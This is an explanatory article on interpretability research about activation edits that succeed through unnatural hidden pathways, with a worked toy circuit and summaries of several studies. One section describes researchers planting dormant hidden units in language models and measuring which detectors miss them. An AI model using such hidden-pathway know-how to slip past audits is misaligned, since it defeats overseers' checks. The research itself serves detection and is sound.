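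For each method, Grant and colleagues computed the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the edited states would have to move to match a set of natural ones. As a baseline, they compared natural states with other natural states. The distance for edited states exceeded the baseline for all three methods. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, since a distance can't show whether the later layers respond to the divergence.

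### A small circuit, dose by dose

To show how an edit can succeed through the wrong mechanism, Grant and colleagues built a circuit small enough to follow by hand. The hidden state has four numbers, (a, b, c, d), which feed three ReLU units:

- Unit 1: ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- Unit 2: ReLU(b − 0.5)
- Unit 3: ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states.

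| Natural state | (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 3 is inactive in all four states. The average of the A states minus the average of the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to either B state gives a positive score. Grant and colleagues examine only the full edit, but the formulas give the score at every dose.

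For B1, the edited state is (0.5α, 0.5α, 1, −0.5α). Units 1 and 2 stay at zero up to dose 1, while unit 3 receives 1.5α − 1, which becomes positive at a dose of 2/3. The edit therefore reaches class A entirely through a unit that no natural state activates. The straight path from B1 to the natural state A1 instead reaches class A through unit 1, whose input, 0.75α − 0.5, also becomes positive at 2/3.

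| Dose | B1 plus mean difference (unit 3) | B1 to A1 (unit 1) | B2 plus mean difference (unit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two curves that start from B1 are both flat up to the same threshold and then rise in a straight line. One is exactly twice as high as the other, so dividing each by its value at dose 1 makes them identical. A clean monotonic curve is therefore not enough to show that an edit works through the natural mechanism.

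The same vector is much less of a problem for B2. The score rises from the start, through unit 1, and at dose 1 the three units output 0.25, 0 and 0, exactly as they do for A1. The rest of the network therefore receives the same values as it does for A1, although the edited state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), is not a natural state.

### A blend of two valid states

Interpolating between the two class-A states gives (1 − α, α, 1, 0). Unit 1 falls from 0.25 to zero at a dose of 0.5, and unit 2 rises from zero after that. The score falls from 0.25 to 0 at the midpoint and then rises to 0.5, so the midpoint of two class-A states is outside class A. In this circuit the failure occurs at only one dose, but if units 1 and 2 subtracted 0.6 instead of 0.5, it would occur at doses from 0.3 to 0.6. Each unit responds to one kind of class-A state, and a blend may have too little of either kind to activate its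 unit.

The midpoint is also the average of the two class-A states, which weakens a test that Grant and colleagues propose. They move the edited state to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A states. The score then drops to zero, which they take to confirm that divergence caused the original effect. But for both B1 and B2, the nearest such point is the midpoint, whose score is zero in any case. The test therefore also rejects the edit of B2, even though it activates the same unit as A1 by the same amount. Checking which units are active would separate the two edits correctly.

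### The same edit in another context

Grant and colleagues extend the circuit to show a dormant change. A new layer computes three class scores:

- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + half of unit 3
- B: 0.25
- C: unit 3 + k − 1

Here k comes from the context, and a tie goes to the earlier letter. With the full edit, B1 has scores of 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and k − 0.5 for C. The answer is A when k is at most 0.75 and C when k is higher. None of the four unedited states gives C until k is above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts with a low k would see the edit work as intended.

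A dose sweep in the wrong context would look different. With k = 1, the answer would change from B to C at a dose of about 0.83 and would never be A.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Grant and colleagues' warning has a precedent in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which concerns patches that change a state along only one direction. Its example is a network that turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The input therefore affects the output only through the third number. The first number varies with x but has no effect on the output. Changing the second number would affect the output, but the network always sets it to zero.

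Suppose x is 1 and the experimenter patches from a run where it is 5. Patching the third number at dose α gives an output of 1 + 4α. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) instead changes both of the first two numbers, because the two runs differ in the first. The hidden state becomes (1 + 2α, 2α, 1), and the output is again 1 + 4α. The two response curves are identical, although the patch along (1, 1, 0) acts through the second number, which is zero on every natural input.

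*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports an example from GPT-2 small, which had to complete a sentence with one of two names. DAS found a direction in the neuron activity of one feed-forward layer that reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Removing the part of that direction in the null space of the layer's output matrix left a reduction of only 13.5%. Patching all of the layer's neurons slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name. A direction in the residual stream after the same layer lost much less of its effect after a similar removal, going from a 140.7% reduction to 127.5%. Patching the whole residual stream state gave a reduction of 123.6%.

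The paper argues that misleading directions should be common. They can arise in any feed-forward layer between two components that pass information along the residual stream, because the layer's neurons will vary with that information whether or not the model uses those neurons. Even when the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, a direction with an even stronger effect on the output could still be found.

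Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They see no reason why a good explanation should avoid directions that the next layer ignores, since natural states vary partly in those directions. They apply the null-space test to the third number in the example network, which is plainly the correct answer. Removing the null-space part of its direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect, so the test rejects the correct direction.

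This result depends on the length of the remaining vector. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code rescales it to length 1, which they expect to make the problem worse. In the example network, rescaling restores the full effect, because the output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and the patch replaces everything along it. But the misleading direction also passes with its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct direction does. So neither version of the test works in this network. The real layer writes to 768 dimensions instead of one, so a direction doesn't pass automatically there. The drop to 13.5% is therefore more informative.

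Wu and colleagues also object that the GPT-2 patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, against around 85% in one of their own studies, and call this a failure to find any relevant structure. That conclusion is too strong, since the patch still lowered the typical odds for the correct name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Their objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. That experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may have learned only to produce the second answer.

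The main disagreement is over whether a layer whose total contribution is close to zero does nothing for the task or contains two useful parts that cancel. If the parts cancel, a patch along one direction would upset the balance. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* concedes that nobody has a good definition of the true mechanism, and that rotating the coordinates swaps the roles of the correct and misleading directions in its example. It still considers cancellation in layer after layer unlikely. The best evidence against cancellation is the result with random weights, because a layer that has learned nothing can't contain a learned mechanism. That result doesn't show how often trained directions mislead researchers in practice.

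### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created cases where the true answer is known. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the normalised input to a later feed-forward layer and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u · x on any of their test prompts. The unit is then silent on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. An edit that pushes x far enough along u activates the unit, which can change the answer.

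The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". In the simplest version, the planted units were new neurons that wrote directly to the output. In another version they drove one existing neuron, and in a third they drove 64. In the hardest version, they drove 128 existing neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unusual.

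Liu and Chen made 1,405,500 edits across 928 configurations, including full patches, mean differences at doses from 0.1 to 5, and DAS directions. They then recomputed each result with the planted units switched off. If an edit had produced the intended answer but the answer flipped back in this second run, they counted it as a success through the wrong mechanism.

The scores below show how well several measures distinguished wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. Each score is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

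| Measure | Lowest and highest average score |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state, or to a flat surface fitted through nearby ones | 0.20 to 0.62 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which counts deviations more where natural states vary little | 0.28 to 0.82 |
| Change in output when the unnatural part of the edit is added to natural states | 0.23 to 0.87 |
| Clamping later neurons, pathways visible in single neurons | 0.82 to 1.00 |
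| Clamping later neurons, pathways within natural ranges | 0.39 to 0.94 |

On the pronoun task, the two simplest distances scored below 0.5 in every model. Edits that worked through planted units were usually closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted unit lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, while genuine successes often need a larger one. They chose how strong the planted units were, and weaker units that need larger edits might be easier to detect by distance.

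The distance to the nearest natural state did better at finding edits in which the planted units supplied most of the decision, scoring between 0.53 and 0.84 across all edits, including failed ones. A large distance is therefore a reasonable warning, but a successful edit isn't trustworthy just because its distance is small.

The clamping test targets the later layers instead. Liu and Chen record each later feed-forward neuron's usual range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the edited run with every neuron forced back into its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. The test works well when single neurons leave their ranges. It is almost bound to work for the new neurons, since forcing a normally silent neuron to zero is nearly the same as switching it off. When only the combination of values was unusual, moving the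 later activity close to similar natural activity before clamping raised the score on most tasks, but the score for Qwen on pronouns was still 0.48.

In models without planted units, at most 0.8% of successful edits made with ordinary patches, mean differences or DAS failed the clamping test. This is only partly reassuring because, in the modified models, the same test caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range.

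Training an edit increases the risk, because the training rewards any edit that produces the desired answer. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models whose planted pathways were visible in single neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. They also found suspicious cases in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. After they prevented DAS from using the direction along which the states vary most and the direction it had originally found, 49 of its 154 successes on "is" and "are" failed the clamping test.

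### Distances and active units at every dose

An experimenter can easily record an edited state's distance to the nearest natural state at every dose, but this distance doesn't determine which units the edit activates. In the small circuit, editing B1 and editing B2 produce states equally far from the nearest natural state at every dose (0.87 at full strength), but only the B1 edit activates unit 3. Adding any multiple of (−2, 0, −5, 3) to a state leaves the inputs of all three units unchanged, however far the state moves.

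*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score other models' answers during training. It flags a patched state if its Mahalanobis distance is large, then labels the divergence harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if it has a large one. A successful edit normally has a large effect, so the library could label the edit of B2 pernicious.

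A more informative check is to record which units are active at each dose and compare them with natural runs. In the circuit, this audit would detect unit 3 once the dose passed 2/3. In a language model, the result depends on the prompts used for comparison. A neuron that is inactive on 1,000 random prompts could still be active on up to about 0.3% of all prompts (the upper 95% limit). The audit also has to cover neurons that are normally active but leave their usual range. When Liu and Chen clamped only neurons that are rarely active in natural runs, the scores for pathways through existing neurons fell to between 0.51 and 0.77. Their clamping test covers only the last position and excludes attention, and later layers may compensate for the clamping.

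### Edits of natural size

Shih and colleagues compared steering vectors with the changes that models make on their own. They gave Qwen and Llama prompts with examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, with the answers mismatched. They then added a function vector to restore the correct behaviour. As a reference, they replaced the last token's state with the one from a prompt with correct answers, at the chosen layer and every later one.

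| Edit | Effect in Qwen, relative to the reference | Effect in Llama, relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural state patched at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' states in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the state the model reaches naturally at that layer.

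A response proportional to the dose could also produce a weak effect at natural size, so the weak effect isn't evidence of a hidden pathway that switches on at high doses. If the response were proportional, dividing the vector's length by 77 would leave an effect of 0.7% in Qwen, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. In Llama, dividing by 26 would leave 3.2%, compared with a measured 1.7%. The natural patch also had almost no effect at one layer, so the model may spread the relevant information over several layers or positions. Testing intermediate doses would show whether the response has a threshold.

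A small edit can also activate a hidden pathway. In the circuit, the mean-difference vector has length 0.87, while B1 is at distance 1 from both class-A states. The full edit therefore moves B1 less than a natural change to either state would, yet it works only through the silent unit.

### Changing the context after the edit

Shih and colleagues' experiments on puzzle states show how changing the context can strengthen the evidence from an edit. They edited the state inside the model, then kept that edit fixed and changed the next move. The model's next state usually changed to match the new move, which would not happen if the model were merely repeating an answer supplied by the edit. The researchers also inserted a real hidden state from another run whose next step conflicted with the current move. In one puzzle, the model followed the current move 80% of the time and the other run's next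 step 20%.

The function vectors did less well in a comparable test. Shih and colleagues gave the output labels new meanings. The unedited models followed the new meanings, but the steering effect didn't reverse to match, and part of it was still tied to the original label.

These tests require the experimenter to know what the model should do in the new context. The puzzles have exact rules, but no rule determines how a cheerfulness vector should affect the answer to a tax question. Nobody can test every context, so a dormant change may remain undetected. Repeating the whole sweep in several contexts is still worthwhile, because a hidden pathway may shift the threshold or change the answer in only some of them.

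### Training edits to stay near natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to prevent divergence by adding a penalty when they trained DAS. For each edit, they averaged natural states that had the intended values of the variables. The penalty increased with the edited state's distance and angle from that average. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate.

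In small networks trained on artificial data with ten classes, training with the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance along the two relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still worked more than 99% of the time. In a separate test, edits were trained on one group of classes and applied to another, and those trained with the penalty transferred better. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

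The average of natural states can be a poor target, though. In the small circuit, the average class-A state has a score of zero, so an edit that matched it exactly would fail. The experimenter could avoid this by treating A1 and A2 as different values, but would first have to know that the network handles them separately.

Liu and Chen put the penalty on the later layers instead, so that training discouraged unusual activity there. In GPT-2 small, on the pronoun task with pathways visible in single neurons, the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted units fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, and the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty can steer training towards the natural mechanism only if the edit has access to that mechanism. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, success became less common with the penalty, but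 at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted units.
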